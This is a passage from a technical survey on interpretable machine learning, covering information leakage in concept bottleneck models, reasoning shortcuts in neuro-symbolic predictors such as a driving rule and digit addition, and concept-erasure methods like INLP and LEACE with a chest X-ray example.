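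Tapli and colleagues recommend a non-linear step inside g, which prevents the two tables from merging into one. Accuracy then depends on the choice of concepts, but non-linearity does not always prevent leakage. The concept network in the digit experiment had two non-linear layers and still leaked.

### What rounding fixes and what it costs

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f removes most of the problem, because it limits each concept to one bit and discards differences such as that between 0.1 and 0.3. But the remaining bit may not match the concept. If g wrongly classifies a digit as a four mainly when the digit is odd, the rounded score still carries some information about parity.

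Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues made a dataset in which one of the two answers was correct exactly when nobody could tell whether the concept was present. Raw scores near 0.5 identified those cases. The model was right 99.7% of the time with raw scores and 51.9% with rounded ones.

One proposed compromise uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The concept network processes the same input many times with different parts switched off, each result is rounded, and f receives the average. If the network is uncertain, the rounded results will differ. This method restored accuracy on the ambiguous data to 95.2% and left the digit test at 50.2%, close to chance. The order of the steps matters, because averaging the raw scores instead brought the digit test back up to 64.9%.

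The problem is larger when the list of concepts omits something the task requires. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were positive. They gave the model labels for only two. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise, it depends on the third. Knowing only the first two therefore allows 75% accuracy, which is what a network trained on their true values achieved. Jointly trained bottleneck models with two scores exceeded 90%. Each score also predicted the missing third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. If the scores were rounded to the correct labels for their two concepts, the model's accuracy would fall to 75%.

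The researchers added a third, unlabelled score to hold the missing information, but it did not reliably capture it. They also tried forcing the model's internal concept representations to be uncorrelated, but the leakage continued. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

### Measuring leakage

A model's concept accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two jointly trained models on computer-generated pictures of simple solids. The models differed only in λ, and both got practically every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced all the scores with the true concept values. Accuracy did not change for the model with λ = 0.1, but it fell by 67 percentage points for the model with λ = 0.01. There were almost no mistakes to correct,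 but replacing a score of, say, 0.8 with 1 removed information that f was using.

Intervening on every concept thus exposes leakage in some models, but it gives one number for the whole model and does not locate the problem. Parisini and colleagues therefore turn the definition into a score for each concept:

CTL = max(0, [I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y)] / H(Y))

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) runs from 0 to 1. A companion measure, ICL, compares how much information two learned concept scores share with how much the two true concepts share. Both measures were near zero for independently trained models with rounded concept scores, but the older Oracle Impurity Score was not. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost under full intervention ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

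In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that all the scores together add about the answer once the true concepts are known. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then measure how much better the second predicts the answer. They tested this mainly on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, although a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

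The two approaches can give opposite results. Suppose two concepts are absent from every image, and each score is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal chance. The two scores are always equal for even digits and always different for odd digits. Neither score alone contains any information about parity or about the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero. Together the scores determine parity, so the measure of Makonnen and colleagues would be one bit. Conversely, if the score for one concept duplicates another concept on the list, their measure is zero because the true concepts already contain that information, but ICL would be above zero.

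In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) rank concepts from the weakest to the strongest correlation between their true values and the answer. They then compare how well a classifier predicts the answer from the scores of the first few concepts and from their true values. If it does much better with the scores, the scores of supposedly irrelevant concepts contain relevant information. They applied this and other measures of concept quality to models whose concept labels came from vision-language models, and found that accurate concepts did not reliably do well on the other measures.

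All of these measures assess only the scores, so a model can pass without using its scores to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM's CTL is so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

### A bottleneck that was never there

Almudévar and colleagues think "bottleneck" was always the wrong name. The concept loss rewards a score for containing the concept, but nothing in the training penalises it for containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

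Their remedy adds a third term to the loss that pulls each score towards a fixed value that depends only on the concept, for example +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A weight, γ, sets the strength of this pull. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which masks small differences between images with the same concept.

They tested this on pictures of simple solids, where the task was to name the shape, and on the bird photographs. In both cases they left some relevant features off the list of concepts and measured how much of the uncertainty about those features the scores removed. For the solids, they left out the colours of the floor and walls.

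| Model | Solids: uncertainty removed | Solids: task accuracy | Birds: uncertainty removed | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Weak pull | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium pull | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong pull | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

For the solids, the strong pull shows that the listed concepts alone give about 30% accuracy. The other 70 points came from leakage. With the weak pull, the scores contained hardly any information about the floor and walls, yet the model still named every shape, so information about the shape itself must have been leaking. A designer who checks only for particular unwanted features can miss this leakage.

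On the bird data, more than half of the measured leakage remained even with the strong pull. Concept accuracy barely changed, but the predictions became less accurate. Almudévar and colleagues say that this loss should not count against their method, because it shows that the predictions rely less on information outside the concepts.

### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a field that accepts such losses will produce models that nobody uses. The argument's premise is that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and designers can't foresee every concept that a later task will need. Formally, I(Y;X|C) is greater than zero, meaning the input X contains information about the answer Y that the listed concepts C lack. A model that has to identify reptiles without the concept "scales" must either get that information elsewhere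 or do badly.

In an experiment with the bird photographs, an independently trained bottleneck model with 22 of the 112 concepts named only 47.6% of the species correctly. A hybrid model, which gives f the 22 scores and 500 additional unnamed numbers, reached 73.3%. Since people who need predictions will seldom give up 26 points of accuracy, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that useful models have to let some information bypass the concepts.

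Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign*, meaning that it does not spoil the concepts, if it meets two conditions. For *sufficiency*, the additional part of the representation must hold all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the listed concepts. For *localisation*, the information about each concept must be in the part that a person overwrites when intervening. If both hold, a person can correct a concept without changing the rest of the representation.

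To encourage this, designers can add a term to the loss that measures the task loss when every concept score is replaced by its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency, provided interventions change only the concept and f is flexible enough. There is no such proof for localisation, only the hypothesis that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that it is simpler for f to read a concept from where interventions put it than for g to store a second copy elsewhere.

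The experiments give this some support. Hybrid models that had responded poorly to corrections responded well after training with the new term, and their scores for the 22 concepts were about as accurate as the independent model's. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's f used for a species. On average, the hybrid trained with the term shared 4.3 of them with the independent model, while a hybrid trained without it shared 2.0. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.5. But we can learn little from this comparison about the combined effect of 500 smaller weights, which presumably supply most of the additional accuracy.

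Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the list that matches the concept's true value. These models undergo random interventions during training, and the network can learn to put more information about the answer into the list that an intervention would select. A correction then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative list, regardless of what the concept means. The researchers found this "alignment leakage" on two of five datasets. This finding weakens the earlier suggestion that a good response to corrections shows that a model uses its concepts as an expert would.

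### Corrections that make the answer worse

A person reviewing 112 concepts will rarely correct them all. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when someone corrects only a few. They prove that a correction can increase the expected error by any amount, even when the model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes. This can happen because f may have learned to use a concept score together with the additional numbers, and a correction changes only the score.

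Espinosa Zarlenga's earlier paper already called benign leakage necessary but not sufficient for useful corrections, so the theorem is less of a reversal than it sounds. The experimental result weakens the defence more than the theorem does, because training with the loss under full intervention reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting some of them.

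Even without leakage, correcting one concept can make a prediction wrong, although correcting all of them would make it right. Suppose a model grades a joint from 0 to 2 by counting two findings, bone spurs and narrowing. A patient has only spurs, but the model mistakes them for narrowing. It counts one finding and gives the correct grade, 1. If a radiologist marks the spurs as present, the grade rises incorrectly to 2. It returns to 1 only when she also marks narrowing as absent. A loss computed only after all concepts are corrected does not penalize this intermediate error.

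Verghese and colleagues add a term that penalises any rise in the task loss as corrections accumulate. Together with the earlier term, it made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and smaller while preserving accuracy. Harm was more common when the list of concepts was less complete, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage.

### The safety objection

Espinosa Zarlenga's paper acknowledges that leakage can let a model exploit shortcuts and can make corrections much less useful after a distribution shift. It calls these concerns legitimate but sets them aside, arguing that shortcuts affect all neural networks, not just those with concepts.

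That reply leaves out what sufficiency requires. The pneumonia detector could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. In the mixed training data, the hospital helped to predict pneumonia, and it probably still would have helped if the model also had a list of findings in the lungs. The additional part of a hybrid model would then have to include the information about the hospital to capture everything in the image that is relevant to the answer. Including it would also lower the loss under full intervention, computed on the same data. So leakage that is benign by definition can still include the hospital shortcut, which fails in Indiana.

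Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes what the model has recorded about spread. Localisation would prevent this by keeping grade and spread separate, but the doctor would still be supervising a recommendation that depends on information the model does not display.

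Whether that is acceptable depends on the requirement. A hybrid model trained with both additional terms may comply if a hospital requires only that a doctor's corrections take effect. But if the hospital requires recommendations to rest only on the listed findings, the hybrid violates the rule by design, however well it responds to corrections.

A strict bottleneck doesn't guarantee compliance with the second rule either, because g can use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict a finding, just as the detector used it to predict pneumonia. But each score in the bottleneck is named for a finding, so the hospital can collect X-rays from elsewhere, have radiologists label the finding, and compare the scores with the labels. It can't do this for the hybrid's 500 unnamed numbers, because they have no corresponding labels.

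## Rules satisfied by the wrong concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, training shapes both the concept scores and the step from the scores to the answer, which is why leaked information can be useful. In a *neuro-symbolic predictor*, designers instead write the second step by hand as a logical rule. A neural network extracts named concepts from the input, and the fixed rule derives the answer from them. Engineers usually train such a system on inputs and correct answers alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. The system can therefore learn a *reasoning shortcut*, which assigns wrong meanings to the concepts but still yields correct answers that follow the rule.

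### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

The driving example mentioned earlier, from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, uses this rule:

stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light

The network takes a dashcam image and outputs a probability for each concept, say 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this type, adds up the probabilities of all the combinations for which the rule requires stopping. The only other combination is no red light and no pedestrian. If the two concepts are independent, its probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. When the correct answer is "stop", the loss is −log 0.92, and training pushes the probability of stopping towards 1.

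Exchanging the scores, so that "red light" gets 0.2 and "pedestrian" gets 0.9, leaves the probability of stopping at 0.92 and the loss unchanged. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever it sees a red light, therefore stops exactly when it should. So does a network that reports a red light in both cases. More images will not correct either network, even if the images include every combination of pedestrians and lights.

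The confusion matters once someone reuses the concepts under a different rule. Suppose an ambulance on an emergency call may cross a red light as long as no pedestrian is in the road. Engineers reuse the network from the car, which has a perfect record, and replace only the logic. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the network classifies this as a red light and no pedestrian, so the new rule allows the ambulance to go.

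This failure differs from the pneumonia detector's shortcuts, which depended on a correlation between the hospital and the disease. The network can confuse pedestrians with red lights even if the two never appear together, because the rule gives the same answer for both.

### Counting the wrong meanings

Let g stand for the true values of the concepts in a scene and c for the values that the network reports. The rule is a function β from concept values to answers. A *concept remapping* α describes what the network reports in each true situation, so c = α(g). The intended remapping leaves everything as it is, α(g) = g. A remapping fits the training data perfectly if

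β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved that counting these remappings counts the solutions that training cannot tell apart. Subtracting the intended one gives the number of reasoning shortcuts:

shortcuts = (number of remappings α that fit) − 1

The theorem assumes that the image determines which concepts are present, that each combination of concepts leads to one answer, and that the network always outputs the same values for the same true combination. Researchers call shortcuts that meet the last condition *deterministic*.

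The driving example has four possible situations: no pedestrian or red light, a pedestrian only, a red light only, and both. Only the first leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the network can report any of the three for each of them. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that give the correct answers, of which 26 are unintended. In general, if the data contain every situation and the network can learn any remapping, an answer shared by n situations contributes a factor of nⁿ, and the total is the product of these factors.

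In 15 of these 26 shortcuts, the network reports only a red light in at least one situation with a pedestrian, so the ambulance would drive at the pedestrian. Another 8 make the ambulance wait at red lights it could cross. In the last 3, the network confuses "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which doesn't change what the car or the ambulance does.

Concepts are *identifiable* if the data and assumptions determine them uniquely. Marconato and colleagues show that concepts are not identifiable from the answers if the rule gives the same answer for different concept values and the network is flexible enough. They prove this by taking the images with one combination of concepts and having the network report another combination that gives the same answer. The network's answers don't change, so it fits the data just as well, even with unlimited data and a correct rule.

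A network can also mix several shortcuts, for example by giving equal probability to "pedestrian" and "red light" whenever either is present. Under the same assumptions, all such mixtures in systems like DeepProbLog consist of deterministic solutions. So if there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no mixed ones either.

The number of deterministic shortcuts also does not depend on how a system applies its rule. The *semantic loss* penalises a network during training when its outputs conflict with the rule. *Logic tensor networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth. *Abductive learning* works backwards from the correct answer to concept values that would explain it, then trains the network on those values. All these designs agree with the rule when the network is certain of its concepts, so they all have the same deterministic shortcuts.

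### Learning digits from their sums

The standard test case is addition. The system sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. Suppose the training data contain just two pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the same network reads each digit separately. The network could read 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 = 9, and read 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 1 + 4 = 5. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second give the right sum, so 60 combined readings fit the data.

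More data or more rules reduce this number:

| Training information | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| Sums, products and which digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The two sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

The equation 5 + 5 = 10 is useful because it has only one unknown, which forces the network to read 5 correctly. Once the 5 is known, 4 + 5 = 9 determines the 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3, which in turn determines the 2.

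Sums and products do not depend on the order of the digits, so for these two pairs, a network that consistently exchanges 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, still gets every answer right. The overview's statement that sums and products together leave only the intended reading is therefore not quite right for these pairs. Asking which digit is larger rules out these exchanges.

### How often trained networks take a shortcut

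A count shows how many wrong solutions exist, but training might still tend to find the right one. To test this, Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks on two tasks whose data contained every combination of concepts. For each design, they kept training new models until 30 fitted the data almost perfectly.

In the first task, the system received three bits and had to say whether the number of ones was odd. Four combinations lead to each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings preserve the correct answers. All the trained models learned a shortcut. In the second task, digit addition with all 100 pairs, the share that did so was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for logic tensor networks.

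These models processed all the bits, or both digits, at once. When the researchers made the network process each bit or digit separately, the figure dropped to 0% in every case. This is because, when the same network reads each image in a pair of identical digits, their sum is twice its reading, so only one reading is possible.

Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, none of which combined an even digit with an odd one. A network could then read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 and still get the sum right for every pair of even digits in the data. The researchers scored both sums and digits with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A network trained with the semantic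 loss scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

Adding labels for just the digits 4 and 9 raised the digit score to 21.5 for the semantic loss and left it below 1 for the other two designs. In theory, these labels would have determined all the other digits, but the theorem applies only to models that fit both the sums and the labels perfectly, and training did not reliably produce one. Adding a term that encourages the network to use all ten digits brought the score to 98.6 for logic tensor networks and 88.0 for DeepProbLog, but only 41.5 for the semantic loss.

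The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from driving videos. The system had to decide whether to move forward, stop, turn left or turn right, using 21 yes-or-no concepts such as "road clear" and "red light". By the researchers' formula, the number of ways to remap these concepts and still satisfy the rules has about 900 digits. They tested DeepProbLog because it guarantees compliance with the rules.

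| Training of DeepProbLog | F1 on actions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, encouraging varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, labels and encouraging varied concepts | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Without concept labels, the network predicted a single combination of concepts for some actions, whatever the scene contained. Training with labels improved its concept predictions but made its action predictions slightly worse. The action predictions were far from perfect in both cases, so the low concept scores probably reflect ordinary mistakes as well as shortcuts.

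All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and researchers designed some of them to provoke the problem. According to the overview, nobody can easily tell how common reasoning shortcuts are in real applications.

### Symmetries in the constraints

A network can swap pedestrians and red lights because the rule treats them alike. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace reasoning shortcuts in general to such symmetries. In their opening example, a network must label four images, one each of 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit once. Its labels for the 0 and the 3 must add up to 3, and so must its labels for the 1 and the 2. Eight assignments meet these constraints, because swapping the digits within either pair, or swapping the two pairs, leaves both sums unchanged.

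Suppose a designer also requires the network to read the 1 as 1. It must then read the 2 as 2, and only the 0 and the 3 can still be swapped, which leaves two assignments. The paper gives four, which is the number if different images may receive the same digit.

An obvious way to check a set of constraints for shortcuts is to swap two concepts and see whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that constraints free of shortcuts must break under every such swap, but that this is not enough to rule shortcuts out. For example, suppose a model reads three images as digits, and each reading must be one step after the previous one, with 0 following 2. The readings 0, 1, 2 satisfy this, but so do 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1. Swapping any two digits breaks the constraints, but shifting all three by one step does not.

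The researchers also give an algorithm that searches for an alternative assignment and, if it finds one, adds a constraint to exclude it. Repeating this removes every shortcut in at most as many rounds as there are shortcuts. But the search can be slow, because deciding whether a set of constraints has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to check once found, but no known method can quickly establish in every case that none exists.

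Designers can do such an analysis before they train anything, because it needs only the constraints and a list of concepts. It can show that the wrong concepts would satisfy a rule, but not which of the possible solutions a particular network will learn.

### Remedies and what they cost

The 27 remappings for the driving rule make it possible to compare several remedies directly.

| Remedy | Remappings that fit | What it requires |
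|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Correct answers |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" situations | 9 | People to label those images |
| Concept labels for two of them | 3 | More labels |
| Training on the ambulance rule as well | 4 | Correct answers for the second task |
| Reconstructing the scene from the concepts | 6 | A second network that can redraw the scene |
| Reconstruction and labels for one situation | 2 | Both of the above |
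| Separate processing of pedestrians and lights | 1 | A way to separate them in the image |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can fit every labelled combination of concepts and still get the others wrong. With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are more than two million combinations, although many of them never occur on a road. Labels can also be wrong. In BDD-OIA, the concepts needed for "turn left" were labelled "absent" in many frames that should have had the label "present", and the trained networks learned the error. Engineers can get labels from a large pretrained model instead, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models get even some basic concepts wrong.

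**Extra tasks** work if their rules distinguish concepts that the original rule treats alike. In another of the 2023 experiments, a model trained with the semantic loss learned to add a few pairs of the digits 0 to 3. It scored 99.5 on the sums and 0.0 on the digits, because the only alternative reading of the digits that fits the sums gets all four wrong. When the model also had to predict products, the digit score rose to 99.8. But designers have to find a suitable second task and collect answers for it, and the overview lists constructing such tasks as an open problem.

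**Changing the rule** requires no new data. The overview suggests adding that a light cannot be red and green at once. A network shown a pedestrian and a green light can then no longer report both a red and a green light. It could still report only a red light, so the extra rule helps only if something else requires the network to report green lights correctly. When the rule is addition, it cannot be changed this way, because any further restriction would make it a different rule.

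Encoding rules differently may also help. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tie each output of the network to one logical statement and report significantly fewer shortcuts than in systems that use soft probabilities. In one of their tests, three different readings of the digits satisfy the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. But their printed rule for the sum 5 accepts only a 2 followed by a 3, while a rule about sums alone would also accept a 3 followed by a 2. Their rule gives the network nearly the same information as concept labels would, which may explain some of the improvement.

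**Reconstruction** adds a second network that tries to recreate the image from the reported concepts and details of style such as handwriting. It penalises the first network for reporting the same concepts in different situations, because the second network can't recreate both images from one description. It does not prevent the first network from consistently swapping pedestrians and red lights, since the second network can learn the swapped meanings. Street scenes are also much harder to recreate than digits.

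**Separate processing** looks best in the table. If the "pedestrian" score can depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" score only on lights, a lone pedestrian can make the car stop only through the "pedestrian" score. But engineers first have to isolate the pedestrians in the image, which requires hand-drawn boxes or a detector that already recognises pedestrians. The method suits digit pairs, where the two images arrive separately, but even there, whether it works depends on the rule. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still answers correctly every time.

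Renaming the concepts after training, using a few labelled images to find out what each one represents, is enough if the network has only swapped their meanings. But in 21 of the 27 remappings, at least two different situations produce the same report, so renaming the concepts cannot distinguish them.

### Networks that report their own ambiguity

If none of these remedies is practical, engineers can at least try to make the system uncertain about the concepts that its rule does not determine. Suppose they trained 27 networks, one for each remapping that fits the driving rule, and averaged their predictions. When there is a pedestrian and no red light, nine networks would predict only a pedestrian, nine only a red light, and nine both. The average probability would be two thirds for each concept, even though all 27 networks would output "stop". On an empty road with no red light, all 27 would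 correctly predict neither concept.

The average has to keep each report whole. If a system stored only the two probabilities and treated them as independent, the chance of "neither" would be 1/3 × 1/3, or one ninth, and the system would no longer be sure to stop. Many neuro-symbolic predictors assume independence because it speeds up the calculation. According to the overview, the assumption keeps them from representing this kind of ambiguity under most rules, and in practice they tend to be very confident even about concepts they get wrong.

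A method called bears approximates the ideal average with a small group of networks and a loss term that pushes them towards different solutions. Five to ten networks were enough in practice. NeSyDM, a later alternative, trains a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so that each can depend on the others. Its confidence reflected its accuracy at least as well as that of bears, and its concepts were at least as accurate on unfamiliar data.

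Both methods can flag possible shortcuts and help people choose which concepts to label first, but neither removes any shortcuts. In experiments, asking for labels where bears was uncertain worked better than asking for them where an ordinary predictor was uncertain. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have found the same wrong solution.

### What the rule still guarantees

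DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any answer that conflicts with the rule and the reported concepts, even on unfamiliar images and regardless of what the concepts mean. The semantic loss does not guarantee this, because it applies the rule only during training and the network later answers without it. Marconato and colleagues conclude that reasoning shortcuts are not a problem for a user who needs only accurate and consistent answers on familiar cases.

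But the guarantee covers only the relation between the answer and the reported concepts. As the Tempe crash illustrated, a system that never reports the pedestrian breaks no rule about pedestrians. Similarly, a network can satisfy an "if … then" rule by never reporting the "if" part. Takemura and Inoue describe a digit classifier trained without any labelled sixes. A rule was supposed to fill the gap: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it shows a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down image, but then it learns nothing about sixes.

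Explanations also lose their value. When the car with confused concepts stops for a pedestrian, it reports a red light as the reason. The report accurately describes the car's calculation, even though there is no red light on the street.

Reusing a network can spread the error to new concepts. For example, engineers might extend the car's rule to cover stop signs and continue training the same network. Because the car must stop at both stop signs and red lights, the network may add stop signs to its "red light" concept, which already includes pedestrians.

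The problem grows if the system also has to learn the rule, as a concept bottleneck model does. Suppose the task is to output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even, and the training data contain every type of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could code even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then learn to subtract the second code from the first. This gives the right answer for all the training pairs, but for a 2 followed by a 3 it gives −1 instead of 1. The digits' codes are sensible but the rule is wrong, so labelling the concepts would not have revealed the mistake.

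Large pretrained models may avoid some of these confusions. Marconato and colleagues expect that matching vast numbers of images with captions forces a model to separate simple concepts such as colour and shape, much as labels and extra tasks do. They also describe a related failure in language models. When researchers prompted the models to name the concepts in a problem and write a program that uses them, the models sometimes invented concepts that did not match the input, yet the programs still produced the right answers. Nobody has yet extended the counting theorems to such systems, because the theorems require a fixed rule and these systems have none.

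## Rules imposed on a model's internal representation

Labels, extra tasks and logical rules affect which concepts a network outputs. Designers can also impose a rule on the network's internal representation z, such as "do not encode gender" or the weaker "do not rely on gender".

### Erasing a concept

*Concept erasure* changes a representation so that probes can no longer detect a given concept in it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for the concept, then removes the part of every representation along the probe's direction, which makes that probe useless. It repeats these steps with a new probe on what is left until no linear probe does better than chance.

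The researchers tried this on GloVe, which represents English words as lists of numbers. A linear classifier separated the most "male" words from the most "female" ones with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. A small neural network still reached 85.0% after erasure. The test already defined gender geometrically, because the researchers had chosen the words by their position along the line from "she" to "he".

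A toy example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose a network represents each photograph by two numbers,

z = (background + brightness, brightness)

where background is +1 for water and −1 for land, and brightness varies independently around zero. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives the background exactly. Removing that probe's direction leaves half of the background in each number, and a second round removes everything.

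| Method | What remains of z |
|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (brightness + ½ background, brightness + ½ background) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) |
| Projection along the difference of means | (0, brightness) |
| LEACE | (brightness, brightness) |

The third method removes the direction from the average land photograph to the average water photograph, which here means deleting the first number. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found that one such projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022).

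The last method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), achieves the same protection with the smallest possible average change to the representation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give it as a formula:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W "whitens" the data by rescaling and rotating them so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from z removes the amount of the concept that a linear prediction would give for that example. In the toy example, this amount is exactly the background, so brightness remains in both places.

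To erase information about 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. Even after INLP's 20 rounds of removal, a linear classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### What LEACE guarantees

After LEACE is applied to a representation, no linear predictor of the concept can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, which most probes minimise, is convex. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear predictors are limited in this way if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept.

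One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so if the groups have the same average representation, they also get the same average score. By convexity, replacing every example's score with that average cannot increase the loss, so the linear predictor does no better than a constant guess.

Groups with the same average can still differ in how they spread around it. Take four photographs, represented by two numbers x and y:

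- land: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- water: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy gives every photograph a 50% chance of showing water. But the land points lie along the rising diagonal and the water points along the falling one. The product xy is therefore 1 for land and −1 for water, and a nonlinear probe can use it to separate the groups perfectly.

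The next layer of an ordinary network could do the same by computing |x + y| − |x − y|, which is 2 for land and −2 for water. A linear probe could then read the background from that number.

The example also shows that the guarantee applies to loss, not to the share of correct answers. The linear rule "land if x + y is above 1, otherwise water" classifies three of the four photographs correctly, but training a probe to minimise a convex loss would not produce it.

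The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. Linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure and 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs. Small neural networks had an AUC of 0.863 to 0.903 on the new photographs, so most of the information remained.

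Hiding a concept from nonlinear probes is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that doing so without damaging the rest of the representation is intractable in general, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, present a method that protects against nonlinear probes and measure how much usefulness the representation loses. According to *MANCE* (2026), the method may also change the length of the representation, in which case the model's later layers could not process it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods limited. It derives a stronger guarantee by requiring that the erased representation be independent of the concept and that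 the original can be reconstructed from the erased representation and the concept together.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

If a concept is related to the task, the instruction "do not encode this concept" is not exact enough, even for a method that erases concepts perfectly. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without.

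A perfect detector that gives 1 to every collapsed lung and 0 to every other lung would average 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE makes these two averages equal for every linear score, so it rules out a perfect linear detector. The AUC of a linear detector fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUC of a small neural network, which can use nonlinear information that LEACE does not remove, fell by only 0.021.

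The erasure did not hide the tube either. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still tell who had a tube with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the erasure. An audit that did not account for diagnosis would have missed this, because the attacker's AUC was then 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from simply guessing "tube" for every collapsed lung.

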